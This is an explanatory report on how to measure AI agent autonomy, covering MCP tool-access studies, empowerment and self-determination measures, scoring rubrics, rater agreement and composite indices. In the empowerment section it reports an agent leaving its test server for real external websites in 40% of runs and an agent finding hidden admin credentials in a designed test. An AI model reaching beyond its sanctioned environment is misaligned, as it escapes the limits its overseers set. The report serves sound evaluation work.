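Most of the evidence on access comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers publish tools in packages called MCP servers, which researchers can collect and classify.

The largest such study, *How are AI agents used?* by Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified 50.6% of them as reading data, 13.4% as analysing it and 36.0% as directly changing something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they labelled.

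Tools that act make up a much larger share of downloads (64.8%) than of the tools themselves. Their monthly share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Stein attributes the growth mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools make it hard to measure access by counting tools, because a browser is a single entry on a permission list, but an agent with the right passwords can use it to send email, buy shares and cancel a lease.

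The download figures are a rough guide to use. Stein had them for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and they leave out servers that run remotely. The figures for published tools probably include many idle ones. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as abandoned or of low value.

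Stein did not record whether the actions were reversible. Waghmare and Sufi did, for a much smaller set of 536 tools on 20 servers. They rated 62.1% as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible, with the rest in between. This means 37.9% can change something, which is close to Stein's 36.0% and is some evidence that both studies measure the same thing. The split by reversibility is less reliable. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he raised 67 and lowered 6, so the true share of irreversible tools may well be higher than 21.5%.

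Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, so irreversible actions seem to be a much smaller share of tool use than irreversible tools are of the tools available. The two samples cover different tools, so the size of the gap means little. But a gap in this direction is expected, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times for each message it sends.

Tool annotations are an unreliable guide to what a tool can change. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server in the sample annotated either all its tools or none. The annotations that do exist are coarse. Waghmare and Sufi converted them into reversibility classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own rating for 118. The two disagreed on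 every tool they had rated R2, because the annotations cannot show that an action can be compensated for.

Write access also matters less if a person has to approve each use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers 1,723 applications that connect language models to MCP tools. Over 90% keep logs and 77.2% let users switch tools on and off, but only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs. In most of the others, the model can call any tool that is switched on. These are public projects on GitHub, so companies' internal applications may be stricter.

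### Empowerment: influence measured in bits

Counting permissions treats each one as equally useful. Information theory offers a measure of outward influence that doesn't need a list of tools at all. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into later states of the world:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here, a is the action, s′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses each action. I(a; s′) is the mutual information, the number of bits one learns about the later state by finding out which action the agent took. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.)

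If nothing the agent does makes a difference, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it has eight actions and each reliably leads to a distinguishable outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If two of those actions lead to the same outcome, only seven outcomes remain and its empowerment drops to about 2.8 bits.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines empowerment over sequences of a fixed number of actions, using only the final state. An agent with two options at each step has at most 1 bit of empowerment over one step, but 3 bits over three steps if all eight sequences end in different states. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

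Taking the maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks at random, the outcome is almost always the same, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it picks the odd action half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment. An agent with 99 equivalent ways to read a file and one way to delete it would also have 1 bit of empowerment, because it has only two distinct options.

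Finding that maximum isn't practical for an agent that reads and writes text, because there are too many possible actions and states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates the mutual information for the actions an agent actually takes, which it calls effective empowerment. The method converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick out the agent's actual observation some steps later from among unrelated ones, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The estimate increases with how much the action helps the networks choose correctly.

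The method works well in small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where its estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly computed values. Song and colleagues found that the score depends on skill as well as access. When they stopped telling a model to reason before each move in the puzzle, its effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, although the rules allowed the same moves. Letting agents see more of their previous steps raised the score, so this measure partly overlaps with memory.

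Its most useful result for coupling comes from a test in which Song and colleagues hid the username and password for a shop's administration pages elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. (Mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The method identified when the agent gained control over more of the site, without being programmed to treat passwords as important. A monitor could use this to detect new access that isn't on any permission list.

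The measure produced questionable scores in two tests. In a simulated customer-service job for a retailer, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they called tools that didn't exist and received a variety of error messages in return. These calls influenced the text the models saw but hardly affected the world. In a web test, an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored high on a copy of Reddit while doing badly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test server for external websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this score as artificially inflated, which is fair if the aim is to estimate capability. As a measure of coupling, though, the high score is arguably right, because the agent had reached more of the outside world than its evaluators intended.

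If actual behaviour replaces the maximum, an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has an effective empowerment of 0, because its action adds no information beyond the situation itself. An agent that pays all the company's salaries every Friday would score 0 for doing so. Giving the agent many different goals reduces this problem by making its actions vary, but the estimate then depends on which goals the evaluator picks.

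Empowerment also does not measure stakes, however one estimates it. An agent that can only save a report under one of eight names has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that can either empty the company's bank account or leave it alone has 1 bit. An evaluator could weight outcomes by how much they matter, but someone would have to judge each outcome, and the measure's main attraction is that it avoids such judgments.

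### How far the surroundings determine the agent

Influence in the other direction has its own measure, from a tradition that thinks of autonomy as self-determination. On the view that Rafiee and Sutton (2026) present in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, an autonomous system organises itself and doesn't merely respond to stimuli. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) made a version of this idea measurable by asking how far a system's own past fixes its next state once one knows the environment. The Python package *autonometrics*, which is still at an early stage, computes it as a ratio:

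self-determination = I(next state; current state | environment) / H(next state | environment)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains after observing the environment. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty that disappears after also observing the system's current state. A score of 1 means that the current state removes all of the remaining uncertainty.

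A simple thermostat shows how this conflicts with coupling. Suppose it turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20°C and off otherwise. It is tightly coupled to the room in both directions, because the temperature completely determines its actions and its actions change the temperature. Its two actions lead to distinguishable temperatures, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, the most that any device with two actions can have in one step. But once the temperature is known, the thermostat's own past adds no information, so the numerator is zero.

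A program that counts upwards on a sealed computer has a self-determination of 1, because nothing outside affects it and its current number fixes the next one. Its empowerment is 0, because it changes nothing outside the computer. If an index put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them, the thermostat and the counter would each get 0.5, although they differ on both measures. An index therefore needs separate scores for how much a system affects its environment and how much its environment determines what it does.

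The ratio is also undefined for a thermostat, because the temperature leaves nothing uncertain and the denominator is therefore zero as well as the numerator. In a benchmark of 405 simulated systems, *autonometrics* had to drop 158 for this reason or because their state never changed. Most real thermostats have a slightly different design with two thresholds, for example turning on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and keep their current setting in between. Between the thresholds, the previous setting determines whether the heating is on. The past then accounts for all the uncertainty that the temperature leaves, so the ratio is 1, its maximum. Few people would say that the second thermostat is much more autonomous than the first.

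Anyone using the measure also has to decide where the agent ends. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia point out in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* that measures like this one cannot find the boundary between a system and its environment. Their model had a sensor, a motor and an environment. When the motor influenced the sensor strongly, the two formed a unit that was almost insensitive to the environment. When that influence was weak, all three formed one unit. At intermediate strengths, the boundary moved back and forth as the system ran.

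The same question arises for Agent A's notes in the repository. If the file is part of the agent, avoiding a certain test because of those notes counts as self-determination; otherwise, the behaviour is attributed to the environment and not to the agent's own past. For AI agents, the simplest choice is to count the model, the harness and any memory store the harness keeps as the agent, and everything else as the environment. This boundary is a convention, so an evaluator should state it next to the score.

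### The AAI-Index tool score

Chojecki's index has a Tool Economy axis that might look like a ready-made measure of outward influence. Its raw score is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together:

tool score = (coverage × success × breadth)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the required categories of tool, such as browsers or databases, that the agent uses. Success is the share of tasks it completes to the required standard after the evaluator has changed the interfaces, for instance by moving buttons on a web page or renaming fields in a database. Breadth rises with the number of tool categories, n, towards a chosen maximum:

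breadth = log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)

Suppose an agent uses four of five required categories, so its coverage is 0.8. It completes half its tasks after the interfaces change, so its success is 0.5. It works with nine categories of tool out of a maximum of 99, so its breadth is log(9 + 1) / log(99 + 1), or 0.5. The score is the cube root of the product of these three values, or about 0.58. With 19 categories of tool, the breadth would be 0.65 and the score 0.64, so more than doubling the range of tools adds little.

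This mostly measures how well an agent uses tools, rather than what it is permitted to change. A research assistant with read-only access could have perfect coverage, success and breadth, and so score 1 without being able to change any files. An agent with full control of a company's servers would score 0 if it failed every task after a menu moved, though it could still delete a database by accident. Coverage also counts only the tools that the tasks require. If someone gives a scheduling agent the power to make payments, which it never needs, its coverage stays the same, even though a security reviewer would want to find that unneeded access.

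To measure environmental coupling, an evaluator needs to know what the agent can change, starting with the access people have given it. Tool skill should be measured too, as part of capability, because an agent that cannot cope with a changed web page won't have much deliberate influence through it.

### Scores for the two example agents

For the example agents, the indicator is the share of resource classes each can change without approval. In this invented case, the evaluator lists ten classes in the company's systems: source code, tests, documentation, build settings, software dependencies, tickets, chat messages, the test database, the staging servers (where developers try out new versions) and the production servers that customers use. Agent A can change everything except the production servers, so it scores 0.9. Agent B can open tickets, post alerts in chat and restart the staging servers,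 so it scores 0.3.

These scores have no sampling error, because the evaluator reads them from the permission settings instead of running trials. But they depend heavily on how the evaluator divides resources into classes. The first five classes are all parts of a code repository. If they counted as one class, there would be six classes, and Agent A would score 5/6 (0.83) and Agent B 3/6 (0.5). The difference between the agents would shrink from 0.6 to 0.33 with no change to either agent's permissions.

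The agents' scores would be even closer if they counted the classes of resources each agent actually changed instead of those it was allowed to change. Suppose that, in last month's logs, Agent A changed resources in only four of the ten classes and Agent B did so in all three of its own. The scores would then be 0.4 and 0.3.

Like empowerment, the count also doesn't measure stakes. If Agent B gained control of the production servers, its score would rise only to 0.4, less than half of Agent A's, even though it could then take the company's service offline. Reporting the worst reversibility class each agent can reach without approval would help, but it can be too coarse to distinguish the agents. For example, if customers read the chat channel, both agents can send content to outsiders, which is class R4.

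The words "without approval" tie this score to human independence. If Agent A's owner required approval for every change, that one setting would lower the agent's environmental coupling to 0 and, if approvals count as interruptions, its human independence to 0.02. To avoid this, an evaluator could count everything the agent can change, with or without approval, and measure approvals only under human independence. But the environmental coupling score would then no longer show what the agent can do before anyone has a chance to stop it.

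## Where the scores come from and how far raters agree

The two example agents' scores for human independence come from logs, their scores for goal persistence and cross-session memory from controlled tests, and their scores for environmental coupling from permission settings. Published scales use a similar mix of evidence, plus public documents and language models' judgments.

| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | What it misses |
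|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which actions and approvals the developer provided for | Low, for anyone who has the code | What the agent does when it runs |
| Public documents | What the developer discloses about the product | Moderate, because experts have to read them | Whatever the developer keeps private |
| Controlled tests | How the agent behaves under known conditions | High, and the agent may do damage | How people use the agent outside the test |
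| Usage logs | How much people leave to the agent in practice | Low for the company that holds them | Anything that happens outside the company's systems |
| Ratings by a language model | Patterns across far more records than people could read | Low per record | Anything the records omit, and the model's own consistent errors |

### Reading the code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from its orchestration code, the part of the harness that routes messages between models, tools and people. The method is cheap and safe because it doesn't require running the agent.

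The taxonomy divides autonomy into impact, which covers an agent's possible actions and its environment, and oversight, which covers the other three attributes in the table below. To try it out, three researchers scored each of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and then agreed on a final rating for each.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Applications rated low / middle / high |
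|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code the agent writes | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Container with extra limits | Ordinary container | Local machine and internet | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults anyone | 2 / 1 / 7 |
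| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

(A container is an isolated environment that keeps the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on.)

To score an application, a rater searches its code for particular settings. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set human_input_mode to ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER, which correspond to low, middle and high autonomy. For orchestration, the rater looks for a maximum number of rounds, and the application gets the high rating if the developer never set one. It also gets the high rating for actions unless the developer explicitly switched off code execution, so an application can score high because its developer left these settings unchanged.

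Defaults therefore have a large effect on the results. Most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight. Composio's developers consistently overrode a different default, the container, and let agents run code outside it. Some of the ten, including Composio, are platforms on which users build their own agents. Their ratings describe what the platform permits, and a particular agent built on it may be much more restricted.

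A setting can also give the wrong idea of how much people are involved. With human_input_mode set to ALWAYS, an agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also supplied an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. It would still get the low autonomy rating with no user present.

Applying the rules takes more judgment than looking up settings. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one helper agent that consults a person and others that don't. Under the scoring rules, this mixture belongs in the middle, but GraphRAG was finally rated low and Dream Team high.

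Cihon and colleagues leave out how specific an agent's goals are, how it deals with other agents and what it does when something fails, because these depend on the model or on conditions while the agent runs. Someone inspecting Agent A's code would see that it can write to the repository, but couldn't tell whether it would still be working on the same bug after 30 distracting steps.

### Reading public documents

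Outsiders usually can't read the code of commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents, 23 of them fully closed source, so it relies on documentation, websites, demos, published papers and governance documents available by the end of 2025. Seven of its authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale from 1 (the user directs everything) to 5 (the user only observes). They tried some of the products' interfaces but ran no experiments.

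Each annotator rated certain fields for all 30 agents, which makes the ratings in each field easier to compare between products. But if the annotator who rated autonomy was generous, every agent's autonomy level is too high.

The levels differ widely by type of agent. Chat assistants are mostly at Levels 1 to 3, because they complete one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. The five browser agents are at Levels 4 to 5. Two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, give users almost no way to steer them while they carry out a request. The thirteen enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents for their own work, are at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs an agent. The finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email.

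Most agents got a range of levels. Within a single chat product, an ordinary conversation can be Level 1 and a "deep research" task Level 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent covers Levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. A single score for a product like this would mostly depend on which feature the rater had in mind.

For platforms that create agents, the annotators assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. They rated HubSpot's Breeze agents Level 5 once deployed, because a change in the data can start them and they can then work without approval. But Breeze requires approval of actions by default, so a customer who keeps that setting has an agent much less autonomous than its rating. The rating is a better guide to what a platform makes possible than to the agents its customers run.

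The annotators found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the safety and evaluation fields, they found none for 135 of 240 (56%). Enterprise agents had the largest share of missing safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). The types that can run at Level 5 therefore have the least public evidence about safety. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of them have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

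Missing information also affects the autonomy levels. For many enterprise agents, it is unclear from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs, so someone scoring human independence would have to guess how much supervision is possible. The annotators wrote "none found" when they found nothing and "none" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. Any index based on documents should keep this distinction. The annotators also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

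### Six systems and one rater

The Autonomous Agency Scale's ratings of six systems, which Presgraves published in July 2026, are also based mainly on documents. Each level of each dimension has a one-sentence threshold test. For environmental agency, a system passes the Level 2 test if it uses predefined tools when explicitly told to, Level 3 if it chooses tools to suit the task, and Level 4 if it monitors and acts on its environment without a task prompt. To pass Level 5, it must alter its environment to suit needs it has determined itself.

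Presgraves gave each system the highest level whose test the evidence satisfied, quoted the test, and recorded why the system did not qualify for the next level. Presgraves rated every dimension twice, once for periods when a user is engaged and once for idle periods. For idle periods, Level 4 also requires passing the Idle-Gap Test.

For five of the systems, the evidence is a May 2026 snapshot of product documentation, vendors' technical reports, published or reliably reported system prompts, and product behaviour that Presgraves observed directly. When a vendor's claims conflicted with documented behaviour, the documented behaviour took precedence. The sixth system, a companion program called Airi, is Presgraves's own, and its ratings are based on about eleven months of interaction with it.

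Each pair in the table lists the engaged rating first and the idle rating second. The last row gives the two averages.

| Dimension | Airi | Hermes Agent | Manus 1.6 Max | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
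| Social agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Self-awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goal formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Average | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

The three task agents, Hermes, Manus and Claude Code, are fairly autonomous during a task but do little between tasks. Presgraves attributes all their idle activity to schedules, such as Hermes's nightly self-improvement cycle. This part of the result is fairly convincing, because developers normally document whether a product can run on a schedule.

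Airi's lead is much weaker evidence. Airi matches or beats the other systems on every rating, but it is also the only one that Presgraves developed and the only one scored from months of observation. On 16 July, Presgraves also raised its idle rating for goal formation from 3 to 4 because of features added in June, after the May cut-off for evidence on the other five.

Presgraves acknowledges most of these problems, writing that "inter-rater reliability is unknown", calling the scores provisional, and describing the Airi assessment as a developer's self-assessment in which bias cannot be fully eliminated. Presgraves also warns that the dimensions closely follow the design of modern agents, so high scores may partly reflect that match. Presgraves therefore recommends reading the scale as a structured description rather than a fully validated instrument, and invites others to rescore the systems.

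A second rater would probably disagree with some of the ratings. All three task agents got Level 4 for environmental agency while engaged, because they edit files, run code and coordinate helper agents by themselves. A strict rater could easily give them Level 3, since Level 4 requires action without a task prompt and these agents act within a task that a user has given them.

The Level 1 test for self-awareness requires that a system have no internal model of its capabilities or identity. A pocket calculator meets this requirement, so it would score Level 1, although Presgraves uses a calculator as an example of Level 0.

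Someone unconnected with the program could score Airi from the same eleven months of records to find out how much of its lead comes from the rater. Someone could also use Hermes for eleven months and see whether its scores rise, to find out how much of the lead comes from longer observation.

### Tests and logs

Controlled tests depend less on a rater's judgment, since a program can add up the money an agent has put into the wrong stocks. They can also reveal unexpected behaviour and effects that build up over time, which Cihon and colleagues acknowledge they cannot get from code. Designing a test still takes judgment, for example in choosing 30 distracting steps rather than 60. Tests are also expensive. METR, for example, has to pay professionals to do its tasks before it can assign each task a length.

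Usage logs, such as those in Anthropic's studies of Claude Code, show what people leave to agents in ordinary work. The main difficulty is that the company selling the agent usually holds the logs and decides who may examine them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

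### Ratings by a language model

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

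Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work reached AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's own models rated the work. Using models makes it feasible to rate a whole company's research every few months, but the ratings can reflect only what the records contain. If a researcher worked out the approach in an unrecorded conversation and Claude then carried it out from a short prompt, Claude would look more independent in the records than it was.

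The 26% also depends on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. If the model wrongly moved 10% of the lower-rated work up to AL4, a true share of 18% would appear as about 26%. The low February figure is some evidence against an error rate that high, because that rate would have produced a share of around 10% even if Claude led nothing at the time. But the error rate could have risen since then if more of the work now falls near the line. The increase is therefore more credible than the exact level.

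Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, and the lack of a standard method. Neither Raj nor Mint reports how often people who read the same records gave the same rating as the model, though that figure would help.

Surveying the staff instead is not simple. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

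### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. The trouble is that raters also agree by chance, especially when nearly all the cases belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

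Suppose two raters sort 20 agents into high and low autonomy. Both rate 10 agents high and 5 low, and they disagree about the other 5. Their observed agreement is 15/20, or 0.75. The first rater rates 13 agents high (65%) and the second rates 12 high (60%). If each assigned ratings at random in these proportions, both would rate an agent high with probability 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 and low with probability 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. Chance agreement is therefore 0.53, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.47.

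Now suppose that nearly all the agents are highly autonomous. Both raters choose high for 14 and low for only 1, and they again disagree about 5. The first rater chooses high for 17 in total and the second for 16. Observed agreement is still 0.75, but chance agreement rises to 0.71 and kappa falls to 0.14. A low kappa can mean that the criteria are vague or that the agents are too similar in autonomy.

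Cihon and colleagues report agreement among their three raters as Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that handles more than two raters. The second column of the table gives their figures. The third gives an estimate of how often two raters agreed, before the correction for chance. The estimate assumes that the raters used low, middle and high in the same proportions as the final ratings.

| Attribute | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
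|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 78% |

Kappa is by far the lowest for actions. Cihon and colleagues attribute this to code that is harder to review because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. But the estimated raw agreement on actions is almost as high as on orchestration. Eight of the ten applications got the high rating for actions, so raters would agree around 68% of the time by chance. Much of the gap in kappa may therefore come from the choice of applications, and a sample with more restricted agents would show whether the criteria for actions are worse.

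Kappa was 0.64 for all five attributes combined, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement, but the five separate kappas average only 0.54. The combined figure is probably higher because it also includes agreement on differences between attributes. For example, these applications tend to score high on actions and lower on observability. The separate kappas are more relevant for comparing two agents on one attribute, though they are all imprecise because there were only ten applications.

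Agreement between a model and people can be about as good. In Stein's study of agent tools, human checkers agreed with the language model on 81% of the tools they labelled. If the checkers sorted tools into reading, analysing and acting in the same proportions as the model, chance agreement would be about 40% and kappa about 0.68. Sorting tools by what they do is easier than judging who led a piece of research, so this result is weak evidence of how reliable Anthropic's 26% is.

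*The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that at least one other annotator independently reviewed every entry and that 37 of the 1,350 fields (under 3%) had discrepancies, which the annotators settled by discussion. But the fields include facts such as release dates and prices, on which people rarely disagree, so the figure doesn't measure how often two people would give the same agent the same autonomy level.

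The Autonomous Agency Scale has no agreement figure because one person made all 84 ratings. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested agreement on their Functional Intentionality Test either. Both scales have ordered levels, so a study of rater agreement on either should use a weighted kappa, which, unlike ordinary kappa, penalises a disagreement between Levels 1 and 4 more than one between Levels 3 and 4.

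Even perfect agreement would not make the ratings correct. For example, three raters could all find the ALWAYS setting in an agent's code and rate its autonomy low, even though the agent replies to itself every night because nobody is there to answer.

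## Combining the scores into one number

The two example agents now have four scores each, all of them invented.

| Dimension | Agent A (coding) | Agent B (monitoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Goal persistence | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cross-session memory | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Environmental coupling | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Each agent leads on two dimensions, so the overall order depends on how an evaluator combines the scores. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives technical guidelines for building composite indices. For an autonomy index, the main steps are to put the scores on a common scale, choose weights, choose a combining rule and estimate the uncertainty.

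### A common scale

Chojecki converts each raw value r into a score with two anchors, L and U:

score = (r − L) / (U − L)

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The example agents' anchors are all 0 and 1, so this step leaves their scores unchanged.

Choosing the anchors is harder when the raw value is a count or a length of time. Chojecki suggests setting L at the level of a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned agent built on a single language model, and U at the level of a team of experts. An agent that only matches the baseline then scores 0, as if it could not do the task at all. For comparisons with human abilities, Chojecki recommends a non-expert agent for L and a well-educated adult, between the 50th and 75th percentile, for U. Two evaluators could follow this advice and still give the same agent very different scores.

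Linear scaling is also a choice. If the anchors are time horizons of 1 minute and 100 minutes, an agent with a 10-minute horizon scores 0.09 on a linear scale and 0.5 on a logarithmic one.

### Weights

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted arithmetic mean, where x₁ to xₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are their weights:

index = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, Agent A gets 0.600 and Agent B gets 0.575. Doubling the weight of one dimension at a time gives these results.

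| Dimension with double weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Goal persistence | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Cross-session memory | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Environmental coupling | 0.66 | 0.52 |

A much smaller change reverses the order. Agent B leads once memory has more than 1.2 times the weight of each other dimension. Chojecki raises the weight of memory from 1 to 1.25 for software agents, and the same increase here would put Agent B just ahead. If someone picked the four weights at random, with every combination equally likely, Agent A would lead 54% of the time.

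Chojecki's software weights also contain a small error. Software has no body, so Chojecki removes embodiment's weight of 0.5 and says it is split equally among planning, memory and tools. But each of the three gains 0.25, which adds up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. The effect is minor because the formula divides by the total weight.

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* lists several ways to set weights, including equal weighting, expert opinion, budget allocation (experts divide a fixed number of points among the dimensions) and statistical methods such as factor analysis. It also advises considering whether the weights should account for correlations between indicators. The weights in an autonomy index probably should, because memory and human independence overlap.

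Equal weights still reflect a choice by the evaluator, because their effect depends on how the subject is divided into dimensions. If memory were split into two dimensions, one for facts and one for skills, and each agent scored the same on both, memory would count twice and Agent B would lead.

### When a high score makes up for a low one

The arithmetic mean lets a gain on one dimension offset a loss on another, which is called compensatory aggregation. With equal weights, an agent that loses 0.3 on goal persistence and gains 0.3 on memory keeps the same index. The European Commission tells index builders to decide whether to allow this before they pick a rule.

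In the Agency-Risk Index, a high score in one dimension can fully offset a low score in another. Wang and colleagues score four criteria from 0 to 3 in each of three dimensions (autonomy, adaptability and continuity). They divide each dimension's total by 12 and average the three results, which is the same as dividing the total number of points by 36. They stress that they weight the dimensions equally, not the individual criteria, but the two are equivalent here because every dimension has four criteria.

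The index can therefore take only 37 values. Wang and colleagues describe a customer support agent whose index rises to 0.71, but no set of scores can produce that value, because 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72.

The index sorts agents into four tiers, from lowest to highest: up to 9 points, 10 to 18, 19 to 27, and 28 to 36. An agent with full marks for autonomy and none for adaptability or continuity has 12 points and falls in the second tier. An agent with no points for autonomy and full marks for the other two has 24 and falls in the third. This second agent would get more frequent monitoring than the first, even though a person has to approve everything it does. Few real agents would have such extreme scores, but the same trade-off affects ordinary ones. Going from approval of every action to full decision authority adds only 3 points, so an agent with 19 points would stay in the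 same tier after its owner removed every approval requirement.

Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), an older framework for unmanned vehicles, mostly avoids this last step. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in 2007. It scores vehicles on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Each score is a weighted average of detailed metrics, such as the share of a mission that the vehicle's own processors plan and execute. NIST says one could also average the three axes, but the result would be "probably an over-simplified index".

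NIST illustrates the need for three axes with a washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle, though that alone does not make it highly autonomous. Suppose it scores 1 for human independence, 0.1 for mission complexity and 0.1 for environmental complexity, an average of 0.4. A bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers almost continuously through a damaged building might score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 on the same axes, which also averages 0.4. NIST uses the term "autonomy level" only for human independence and treats the other two axes as its context.

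### Multiplying instead of adding

Chojecki combines the ten axes of the AAI-Index with a weighted geometric mean:

index = (x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ)^(1 / (w₁ + … + wₙ))

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Agent A gets 0.456 and Agent B gets 0.533, so Agent B now leads. Agent A falls behind because it scored only 0.1 for memory, and a geometric mean penalises very low scores heavily.

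Chojecki calls the index non-compensatory, but that is true only when a score is zero. Because the index is a geometric mean with equal weights, doubling one score offsets halving another. If Agent B's environmental coupling fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and its goal persistence rose from 0.5 to 1, its index would still be 0.533.

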